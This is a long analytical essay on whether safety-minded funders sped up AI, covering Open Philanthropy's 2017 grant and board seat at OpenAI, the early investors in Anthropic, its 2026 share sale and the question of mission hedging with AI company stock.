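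Elon Musk was becoming a less dependable funder at the same time. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped during talks about OpenAI's future, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk left the board in February 2018.

Microsoft's later investment was far larger than these early donations. The company put $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Musk's lawyer in closing arguments reported by Bloomberg Government. That is more than 400 times the grant. But OpenAI had to survive 2017 and 2018 before Microsoft invested, and $10 million made a noticeable difference in those years.

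### Would OpenAI have found the money elsewhere?

The fullest defence of the grant comes from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for it. He made it in a series of comments on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The comments appear under his name. The commenter also mentions having been on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and The Next Web (2012) reported that Moskovitz was joining that board.

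Moskovitz thinks critics are wrong to believe the grant helped create OpenAI. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have done its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit arm earlier. Alternatively, the other early donors might have given more. Moskovitz hoped the grant had slowed things down, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped them up.

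Moskovitz is right that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, since it had been running for over a year. But another commenter pointed out that few critics dispute this. They suppose that OpenAI would have had less money or worse terms from investors. The same commenter asked why OpenAI would give up something as valuable as a board seat if it had easy alternatives. Moskovitz replied that young companies routinely give seats to major backers, and that Sam Altman's attitude had been closer to "hey would you like to join in on this?" than to that of someone who needed a deal.

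A further objection was that frontier research depends on luck. This commenter compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. A laboratory with more money can draw more times before it has to impress an investor, so an extra $30 million raises its chance of success even if nobody can identify the experiment that the money paid for.

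The size of the effect depends on how much other money the laboratory has. OpenAI received about $117 million in donations from 2017 to 2019. If it had spent all of that on draws, it would have had a 69 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough at the commenter's odds. Without the $30 million grant, the chance would have been 58 per cent. If OpenAI had had $1 billion, the chance would have been above 99.99 per cent with or without the grant. The odds are invented, but the comparison shows that the two sides disagree because the grant matters a good deal if the laboratory is short of money and hardly at all if it is rich.

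Moskovitz rejected the analogy. He replied that OpenAI did not need a result worth $1 billion by the time its money ran out. It only had to raise another $30 million, at any valuation, to keep going until the next result, and he argued that a much less impressive model would be enough for that. He had watched Vicarious raise several rounds as a pure research laboratory, each time needing only an investor excited by the story and some smaller milestones. He added that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the "up to $1B" that its original funders had promised.

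The point about smaller milestones is persuasive. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate objects with unusual dexterity, and built software that beat a team of very strong players at the video game Dota 2. An investor might well have paid to continue that work. The point about the $1 billion is much weaker. OpenAI received about $131 million in donations from 2016 to 2019. It also borrowed $3 million from its own people, which an organisation with $1 billion available would not usually do.

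Without the grant, OpenAI would probably have created its for-profit arm earlier, as Moskovitz says, perhaps by about half a year, since the money due in 2017 and 2018 covered six and a half months of OpenAI's costs. It is hard to tell whether that would have sped up or slowed down AI. OpenAI would have reached large investors sooner, but with less to show them, and might have raised less. Savitt, speaking for Musk's opponent, told the jury that Musk wanted more than half of a for-profit OpenAI and tried to merge it with Tesla. If he was right, OpenAI might have found it harder to refuse Musk without Open Philanthropy's money. A company under Musk's control could have developed AI faster or slower, and Karnofsky had no offer of a seat on its board.

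Based on the filings, Moskovitz's claim that the grant had basically no effect on the speed of AI progress is too strong. The money kept a leading laboratory financially comfortable in two lean years. But OpenAI had enough talent and admirers that other donors could plausibly have replaced the full amount. Even if they had replaced none of it, the grant paid for less than nine months of one laboratory's work, and it almost certainly brought AI as a whole forward by much less than that.

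### Hoffman and the price of an endorsement

Within weeks of the announcement, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI must have been getting something besides money for the seat, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public backing for it as a safety project. The $30 million grant was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to receive. Some people had therefore called the seat a bargain, but Hoffman reasoned that OpenAI would not have given it up just for a sum that meant so little to it.

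Readers raised good objections in the comments. One asked for evidence that OpenAI needed the grant to gain respectability, when it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars had only been pledged, so $30 million might be a significant share of what it could actually spend. Hoffman answered that this would make things worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be substantially enlarging an organisation that increased the danger. So the grant either sped up OpenAI or, if the money made little difference, was really an endorsement.

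The filings show that the reader was right about the pledges. The $30 million was nearly a quarter of what OpenAI's nonprofit received through the end of 2019. This contradicts the main premise of Hoffman's argument, that the sum was too small to explain the deal, but it raises his other complaint. It also doesn't show that the endorsement was worthless, since OpenAI could benefit from both the endorsement and the money.

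Hoffman worried more about newcomers a year later than about what experts thought in 2017. Somebody deciding where to work on AI safety would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list of safety grants and take that as a recommendation. If the other safety organisations on the list also kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, the newcomer would take their silence as a sign of consensus. The endorsement effect is most plausible here because it influences the people who care most about a funder's judgement.

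Nobody has measured the effect of the grant's implied endorsement of OpenAI. One defender of the grant guessed on the EA Forum that OpenAI staff motivated by effective altruism brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, far more than the money did. The same person thought that most of them would have worked there without the grant, and that their presence was probably good on balance because of their safety work and influence. The guess isn't based on data, but if it is even roughly right, the endorsement would have mattered more than the $30 million even if it swayed only a small fraction of those people.

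Hoffman makes the wider case against the grant in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argues that a second strong laboratory would push DeepMind to hurry and skip precautions, and that publishing results would help less careful imitators. He also argues that even if neither laboratory was close to dangerous AI, OpenAI would draw money and talent away from groups that worked only on safety, and take up much of Karnofsky's time. By his count, the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's combined grants to four such groups, including MIRI and FHI.

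Several readers replied that the race did not depend on OpenAI. Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and Google Brain already had large research groups, and one reader thought DeepMind's victories at Go had done far more to prompt Asian investment. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind's lead. Others argued that researchers would take safety more seriously if it came from a lab that also did excellent capabilities work, which was close to Open Philanthropy's own reasoning. Still, the later rivalry between OpenAI and Google looks much like what Hoffman feared. His argument is stronger as a criticism of founding OpenAI than of the grant, which came fifteen months later and could only add to a competition that had already begun.

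### Karnofsky on the board

Every OpenAI filing from 2017 to 2021 lists Karnofsky as a director. He was therefore on the board when OpenAI created its for-profit arm and took Microsoft's first investment, but how he argued or voted is not public. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was unsure what could be shared for legal reasons, and said it is generally hard to show one board member's effect. Another forum member recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes that confidentiality agreements kept secret.

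Both statements may be true, but neither can be checked, and one is second-hand. Confidentiality is normal for a board, but it is awkward for a grant justified entirely by influence, because the funder can never produce its best evidence. By contrast, the harms that critics allege, such as ChatGPT setting off a rush among OpenAI's competitors, are publicly visible.

Karnofsky assessed the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, before the crisis of November 2023. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, which was a plainer concession than he had made in 2017. However, he thought that OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also thought that the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI, since much of its purpose was to take part in early decisions,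 but he did not name a decision that had gone differently because of him. He seems to have counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones, though the sentence in which he ranked it is garbled in a transcript that circulated online.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. His departure ended a partnership that personal ties had helped bring about, just as OpenAI was becoming more important.

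### The seat after Karnofsky

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. People often describe her as Karnofsky's successor, and he may have recommended her, but the published terms of the $30 million grant gave Open Philanthropy no right to choose his replacement. The terms provided a board seat for Karnofsky but did not cover what would happen when he left, so after that Open Philanthropy had to rely on the goodwill of the other directors.

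In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo of Quora, and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Toner later said that after years of innocuous-sounding excuses, "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). Altman returned within days, after most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

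If an ally of Altman had held Toner's seat, the board would have split three to three and could not have removed him. The grant may therefore have contributed to the most serious attempt so far to use OpenAI's nonprofit board against its management. This assumes that Toner would not have become a director without Karnofsky, which is likely but unproven.

Critics take the outcome as proof that the board seat was worth little. The grant's defenders reply that a decision should be judged by what was foreseeable, and that for a day or two traders on prediction markets thought Altman had a real chance of staying out. If he had, the same critics might now call the grant a triumph. One online commenter thinks the mistake came later, when those worried about safety did too little to keep their place on the board.

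Each of these views has some merit, but the weakness already existed in 2017. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it can't make employees stay or investors keep investing, and the more successful OpenAI became, the more its staff and Microsoft stood to lose from a board that put caution first. Open Philanthropy had bought influence over a small nonprofit that depended on donors. After 2019 it was trying to influence a company that didn't need its money and in which it had chosen not to hold shares.

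In September 2026 Christiano, one of the two advisers in the 2017 disclosure, joined the nonprofit's board to serve on its Safety and Security Committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that rapid progress would lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near future, and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. Open Philanthropy's 2017 announcement had no such disclaimer and described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us".

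## The early investments in Anthropic

Karnofsky lost his seat on OpenAI's board because of Anthropic, a rival that seven former OpenAI employees founded at the beginning of 2021. Dario Amodei became chief executive and his sister Daniela became president. Several former employees told Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that the founders left mainly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology and thought those leaders took safety too lightly. Some said personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman also played a part.

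An investor who feared AI led Anthropic's first large funding round, and a prominent donor to effective altruism led the next. By contrast, Peter Thiel backed DeepMind because he liked unpopular investments, and Open Philanthropy supplied only about a quarter of OpenAI's early donations. If safety-motivated funders have sped up AI anywhere, the effect should be easiest to find at Anthropic.

### The rounds of 2021 and 2022

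In May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn led the round. The other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit later renamed Polaris Ventures. A person who declined Anthropic's invitation to invest has written that the round valued the company at $1 billion.

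Anthropic (2021) planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer, understand and rely on. Dario Amodei said the goal was advances that would let Anthropic "build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploy them in a way that benefits people. As far as anyone can tell, he was sincere in expecting "to concentrate on research", but only "in the immediate term". An investor who read this could not have thought that Anthropic would avoid capabilities work or never sell a product.

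Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic, which then had about 40 staff, wanted the money for "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study and improve the safety of models that need a lot of computing power. Amodei also spoke of gathering the pieces for "usable, integrated AI systems", which sounds more like a product than anything in his 2021 statement.

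Tallinn has written that Bankman-Fried and FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic for non-voting shares. That was 71 per cent of what Anthropic raised in the two rounds. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The lack of votes then proved useful, because FTX's bankruptcy administrators took over a large stake in Anthropic without gaining any power over the company.

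### What the investors wanted

Tallinn wanted to displace investors who did not care about safety, as he had at DeepMind. He had known Amodei for years through Yudkowsky's institute. He had offered to fund safety research at OpenAI and regularly met Amodei and others there, but he gave OpenAI nothing, according to Semafor. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch immediately.

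Moskovitz did not give his reason publicly until 2026, when he said that he and Cari Tuna had invested to promote safety. One critic of Anthropic has written that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. If so, Karnofsky's conflict of interest was similar to the one in the OpenAI grant but stronger, because he was by then married to Anthropic's president.

Anthropic's two announcements do not give the other investors' reasons. Bankman-Fried was a leading donor to effective altruism, so he may have hoped the investment would do good, but he also stood to make a lot of money. Schmidt had spent years advising the American military on AI and was at least as interested in keeping the United States ahead as in slowing anyone down. The label "safety investors" therefore fits Tallinn and Moskovitz well, but it is less certain that it fits the others.

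Tallinn had doubts from the start. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up development. Around that time he discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He has since written that the risk of seeming to approve of a new AI company made him hesitate.

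He invested anyway, but did not take a board seat. He wanted a director who would represent his worries, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser worked on AI governance full time and had once run Yudkowsky's institute. A year earlier, he had written that he did not know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, so he was more likely than most to ask whether the company should slow down.

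Muehlhauser joined the board but left in 2024. By 2025 the board consisted of the Amodei siblings, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Trustees who held no shares in Anthropic had chosen Kreps and Hastings, using a power the company created so that someone other than investors would look after the public's long-term interests. Both men know how to build large companies, but neither is known for work on AI risk. Like Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI, Tallinn's arrangement depended on one person and lapsed when he left.

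### "Plan A failed"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic did not sign it. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

"Plan A failed," Tallinn said in April 2023. He complained that AI companies were privately worried but publicly avoided any step that would address the worry. He had found founders who shared his fears, given them money and helped choose a director, yet he could not get them to support a pause, even in a letter. He still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he considered its models dangerous and doubted that anyone should be building them. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power that developers may use to train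 a model.

Tallinn has since judged the decision to invest less harshly. In a 2025 online discussion, he wrote that when he tries to imagine a world in which he had declined, it doesn't look obviously better. The two judgements are compatible, because an investment can fail to make AI safer without making it more dangerous. But he had invested partly to gain influence, and by 2023 he seemed to think he had too little.

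### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". He argues that if one company shows it can build AI responsibly and still make money, customers, employees and governments will start to expect the same of its competitors. A company with its own advanced models can also do safety research on them, and politicians are more likely to listen to its advice. Amodei restated the argument in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and wrote that the strategy works far better when the company is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply.

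The best evidence that Anthropic changed its competitors' behaviour is that they published safety policies similar to its own. In September 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", in which it promised not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic was not the only influence, because the British government had asked leading companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. But Anthropic had published its policy before the summit and had lobbied for the idea, so it probably influenced what the others wrote.

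The policy has since become weaker. Calvin complains that its third version drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop, alone if necessary, when it can't give enough assurance that a model is safe. Amodei defends the change as needed flexibility. He may be right that a company gains little by stopping alone, but the original promise was valuable mainly because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company. Competitors that copied the promise can now drop it too.

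The argument about research is sound in principle, since some behaviour appears only in large models and few outsiders could examine those closely in 2021. Anthropic's results partly support it. By April 2022 the company had studied sudden changes in what large models can do, which requires large models. It had also worked out mathematically how some small language models function, which a university group could have done for a tiny fraction of $124 million. Tallinn admired a later method, "constitutional AI", which uses written principles to guide a model's training and can make a chatbot both better behaved and easier to sell.

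Anthropic's record on policy is mixed. In 2024 it opposed the first version of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. It objected especially to letting the state penalise a company before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 the company backed SB 53, a milder California bill that became law, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version. In 2026 a leak revealed a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

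Amodei's strongest point is that Anthropic has repeatedly made choices that cost it money. His examples include strict filters against help with biological weapons, a delay in releasing its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the clash with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive, though he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left the company little choice. It is hard to explain all of them by profit alone, and an ordinary venture-backed company in Anthropic's place would probably have made fewer. These choices make Anthropic better than its likely replacement, but that does not answer the objection that the world would have been safer with one fewer AI company.

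### The case against a third competitor

In 2021 OpenAI and DeepMind were the only companies that had clearly set out to build AGI and had the staff and money to try. Anthropic became the third such company. The main argument against funding it is that another strong laboratory would push the others to hurry. Tallinn himself worried about this kind of proliferation, and Hoffman had feared the same effect from OpenAI.

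The longest critique came in 2025 from a writer in the AI safety community who regrets the community's early support for Anthropic. The writer argues that Anthropic's founders behaved like "moderate accelerationists" well before 2021. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT, and pushed for GPT-3 to be as large as possible. He and other future founders of Anthropic also published "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. The writer guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

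The 2021 investment cannot have caused anything that happened in 2020, but if all this is true, those earlier events show what the investors could have foreseen. The person who turned down Anthropic's invitation had read a private document in which Amodei set out his views on computing power, and concluded that the founders were unlikely to be careful enough. Tallinn and Moskovitz had at least as much information about the founders but judged it differently. Tallinn knew Amodei well, and Moskovitz could ask Karnofsky, who had shared a house with Amodei.

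Critics also have to explain what the founders would have done without Anthropic. They had decided to leave OpenAI before Tallinn got in touch, so his money did not cause them to leave. If they had found no funding, some might have returned to OpenAI or joined Google, and those companies would have gained some of the world's best builders of language models. Two stronger laboratories might have moved at least as fast as three. But the founders would have had less freedom to build models as they liked, and OpenAI would have faced one fewer competitor.

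Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022. The company could have released Claude then, months before ChatGPT, and started a chatbot boom. Instead it kept Claude for safety research and released it in March 2023, when the public already had something comparable. This is the clearest case of Anthropic giving up a commercial advantage for safety, and it probably depended on the investors, because a venture firm that had put $124 million into a company with no revenue might well have insisted on a launch.

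Anthropic may still have sped up OpenAI, even though it delayed releasing Claude. Rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot reportedly helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to hurry out ChatGPT in November 2022. If so, Claude's existence had some of the effect that its release would have had. The speed-up was probably no more than a few months, because OpenAI was already preparing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. But ChatGPT set off an emergency effort at Google and a widespread rush of investment, so a few months mattered more then than they would have a year earlier.

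### Staying behind the frontier

At least one investor, Moskovitz, thought after talking with Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". That would go further than taking care over a single release. Another outsider, who spoke with Amodei at length in October 2022, had much the same impression. As they understood it, Anthropic would build the best models it could for research but sell only the second best, and would catch up only after someone else had released a better model. Such a policy would answer much of the objection about a third competitor.

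Anthropic employees have since said that this was never an explicit commitment. Someone who followed the company at the time remembers a looser policy of thinking carefully about each release and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. No published document shows which account is right. It may have been an honest misunderstanding, in which Amodei described what he intended to do and his listeners heard a promise. But a founder raising money has a special duty to be clear with an investor on a point like this, and the investor has good reason to get any commitment in writing.

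At first Anthropic behaved as Moskovitz expected. The early versions of Claude were weaker than OpenAI's best model, though they could read much longer documents. But in April 2023, reporters obtained a document in which Anthropic told potential investors that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. Anthropic could build such a model and still keep a promise not to release it first, but few people would invest $1 billion in a company that didn't plan to release its best model.

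In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that its strongest version, Opus, beat competing models on most of the common tests. Anthropic's defenders pointed out that the lead was small and that the newest version of GPT-4 matched or beat Opus on several of those tests. Over the following weeks, using Opus persuaded some sceptics that it had moved the frontier. Either way, Anthropic no longer waited for others to go first. In October 2024 it became the first leading company to release a model that could operate a computer by itself, although that early version worked poorly.

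By 2026 Anthropic was openly arguing that it needed to lead. Calvin's list includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled that episode better, but he makes a similar point at greater length in his reply to Calvin. Calvin also lists $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks, all of which Amodei calls ordinary business.

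They are ordinary for a frontier AI company, but very different from what Moskovitz thought he was funding. The race to the top and a policy of staying slightly behind have nearly opposite effects on the speed of AI. A company that sets out to lead, even for good reasons, adds as much pressure as any other competitor, whereas one that stays behind adds little to the pressure on the leader. Critics who say that Anthropic sped up AI therefore have a much stronger case for the years since 2024 than for the period that the 2021 and 2022 rounds directly funded.

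### Whether others would have paid

Tallinn is sure that his money was replaceable. He wrote in 2025 that well-known AI researchers have no trouble raising funds, and that venture capital firms would probably have financed Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. As he understands it, the founders did not want investors' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. The 2025 critic largely came to agree in the same discussion, and accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

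They may have agreed too quickly. The investor Anj Midha said in an interview that he introduced the founders to 22 venture firms and that 21 turned them down, most of them asking what GPT-3 was. According to *The Early Days of Anthropic*, Podcast Digest's summary of the interview, the founders had hoped for $500 million and had to settle for about $100 million. The introductions also cast doubt on Tallinn's explanation, because founders who wanted to avoid venture capital would probably not have gone to 22 venture firms. Midha has a reason to exaggerate, since the story flatters the few who saw Anthropic's promise, but he gave a specific number of refusals that other investors could contradict.

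A company needs only one willing lead investor, so 21 refusals do not prove that nobody would have invested. If each further firm had an independent 1-in-22 chance of agreeing, 22 more meetings would have had a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one acceptance, and 50 would have had a 90 per cent chance. The true chances were probably lower, because venture firms talk to each other and a start-up that many have refused finds it harder to attract investors. One acceptance might also have brought in $20 million instead of $124 million.

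Critics have paid less attention to the 2022 round, but its money may have been harder to replace. The round was nearly five times as large as the previous one, and it came seven months before the release of ChatGPT showed ordinary investors how much a language model could earn. Few people besides Bankman-Fried would have put $500 million into a company with 40 employees and no product for non-voting shares. The table (which omits several other rounds) shows that amounts of that size became easy to raise only later.

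| When | Who paid | Amount | Multiple of the 2021 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $124m | 1 |
| April 2022 | Bankman-Fried and others | $580m | 4.7 |
| Early 2023 | Google | $300m | 2.4 |
| 2023–2024 | Amazon | $8bn | 65 |
| November 2026 | Buyers in the public share sale | $81.3bn | 656 |

The early investors brought Anthropic forward by between zero and about two years, and they sped up AI as a whole by less, since OpenAI and Google would have kept working in the meantime. If the 2022 round had failed, Anthropic would probably have survived, but it would have entered 2023 smaller and with less computing power. It had already trained the first Claude by about then, mostly with money from 2021. It could have cut its costs and waited, and within a year Google was ready to invest. If the 2021 round had failed as well, there might have been no Claude in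 2022, and the founders might have had to wait for the boom after ChatGPT to start again. Several other groups of former OpenAI staff raised large sums in those years.

Tallinn and Moskovitz's endorsement was probably harder to replace than their money. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. The two men's investment must have reassured them in a way that a venture firm's would not have. Tallinn thinks it plausible, though unclear, that having investors who shared the company's aims helped it recruit.

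The person who declined to invest believes that Anthropic wanted this effect. The company had invited several people from the same community to invest, and as this person remembers it, they would have done so through a pooled fund whose manager held all the votes, a common arrangement for start-ups. But if the small investors had no votes and Anthropic did not need their money, their names were the most useful thing they could offer. Another critic goes further and attributes a very large part of Anthropic's value to the early staff whom such endorsements attracted. Nobody has measured this, and the claim is probably too strong for a company that now has more than 5,000 employees, though it is more convincing for the 40 who were there when it trained the first Claude.

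Investing also gives people a reason to keep quiet. The same critic argues that shareholders who attack a company lose access to its later funding rounds, and that they would lose money if governments took their advice and restrained it. Tallinn and Moskovitz are partial exceptions. In April 2023, while he still held shares, Tallinn questioned whether Anthropic should be building its models at all. In 2025, after the critic suggested that he publish his concerns about a start-up before investing in it, he also agreed that an investment can look like approval. Publishing such concerns would have little downside for him. If he had done so with Anthropic, the researchers who joined in 2021 would have known that its lead investor was worried about proliferation.

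### The share sale of November 2026

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026. Investors bought at $83 a share despite growing concern about an AI bubble (Ruwitch, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, 2026). The price was above the company's expected range and valued it at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading (Inquisitr, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). By 28 November the company's market value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion to closer to $1 trillion.

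The sale raised about 115 times as much as the 2021 and 2022 rounds together. Most of the money came from investors with no particular interest in AI safety, although Anthropic had warned them in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic has therefore now raised far more from such investors than any money Tallinn's investment displaced in 2021.

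Around the time of Anthropic's IPO, Moskovitz distanced himself from the company. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes his statement to The New York Times: "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He added that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and all other frontier developers should slow down. The couple had moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. This makes his criticism more credible, because he had nothing to gain from it. The criticism is also some evidence that early investors can speak freely.

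Others in the safety community were harsher. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety, spoke to the crowd. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

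That is a surprising thing to say about a company that many of the same people helped to staff and finance. Someone who believes that no company can yet control very powerful AI will worry most about whichever one seems likely to build it first, however many precautions it takes, so they need not think Anthropic is the least careful. On that view, the early investors made a mistake by helping a company reach the frontier, even a careful one.

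An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision. The company said it had tried to prove that a cautious developer can also do well as a business, and to get its rivals to compete on safety. Before ringing the opening bell at Nasdaq, Dario Amodei said that AI would go far better if people were obsessed with safety than if they paid it little attention.

Amodei's remark doesn't address Moskovitz's complaint, which was about speed. A race to the top doesn't require any company to slow down, because companies can compete to have the best safeguards while still racing each other to the next model. Moskovitz had been an observer on Anthropic's board, where he could listen and advise but not vote.

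## Safety grants paid for with AI company shares

By the time Dustin Moskovitz called on Anthropic to slow down, the company's growth had made his original stake worth billions of dollars. A safety-motivated funder with such a stake can keep it, sell it or give it away. Keeping the shares brings in more money for safety work if the company does well, but it also gives the funder a reason to want that outcome. Selling removes that reason but gives up any later gain, which can be large. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put Anthropic's valuation at $380 billion in February 2026, and the company listed in November at $1.5 trillion. A funder who gives the shares away no longer profits from them, but the recipient then faces the same choice.

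### Where the Moskovitz and Tuna stake went

A spokesman for Moskovitz and Cari Tuna would not tell The New York Times which nonprofit received their Anthropic stake in early 2025, according to the article that Jacobine quotes. Outsiders therefore don't know how many shares the nonprofit received, whether it has sold any, or who decides how to spend the money. If the couple control the nonprofit, Anthropic's growth still affects how much they can give.

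American private foundations must list their investments in their tax returns, so the answer may eventually become public. The latest return in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, when Good Ventures had $7.94 billion in assets. The couple moved the stake after that, and it may not have gone to Good Ventures.

Good Ventures has made safety grants while owning shares in other companies that profit from AI. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 lists $193 million of shares in Google's parent company Alphabet, $135 million in ASML, which makes machines for producing advanced chips, $68 million in Amazon and $31 million in the chip designer AMD. Those four holdings made up more than a sixth of the foundation's $2.4 billion in company stock. In the same year, the foundation gave $9.2 million to the Center for AI Safety,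 a research and advocacy group.

Good Ventures held 28 times as much Alphabet stock as Apple stock. A fund that tracked the stock market would have held more Apple, because Apple was the larger company. The imbalance looks deliberate, but a tax return can't show whether the foundation wanted protection against fast AI progress or just expected the shares to rise.

### The founders' pledges and the $40 billion estimate

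Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, worked out from Anthropic's securities filing that each founder holds about 240 million shares, or 1.4 per cent of the company.

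Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the listing price, into donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity, which owns the assets while the donor recommends grants. Amodei still votes the donated shares under proxy agreements.

Anthropic has set aside 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price, for a Public Benefit Fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company expects much of its safety research to continue in-house, so the fund may not pay for much outside safety work. Anthropic also offered to match early employees' donations three to one. Many staff cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion.

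Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor in September 2026 that this wealth could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. He assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares and that the new donors would spend 10 per cent of their assets each year. If 5 per cent of the $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient plans to spend on it in 2026.

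The money may arrive slowly or not at all. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

### Mission hedging

Some donors have a reason other than personal gain to keep their shares. Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor works on gets worse, so that more money is available then. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2015), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran showed that it could be better for a charitable endowment to buy more shares in a company whose activities it opposes, if the company's returns rise with those activities. The usual responses are to sell the shares or ignore the conflict. The published version (2019) introduced the idea to a wider audience of economists.

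*A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt, 2018) gives the example of a foundation that exists only to prevent dangerous climate change. The foundation might invest in fossil fuel companies so that it would have the most money to give when the world was burning the most fuel.

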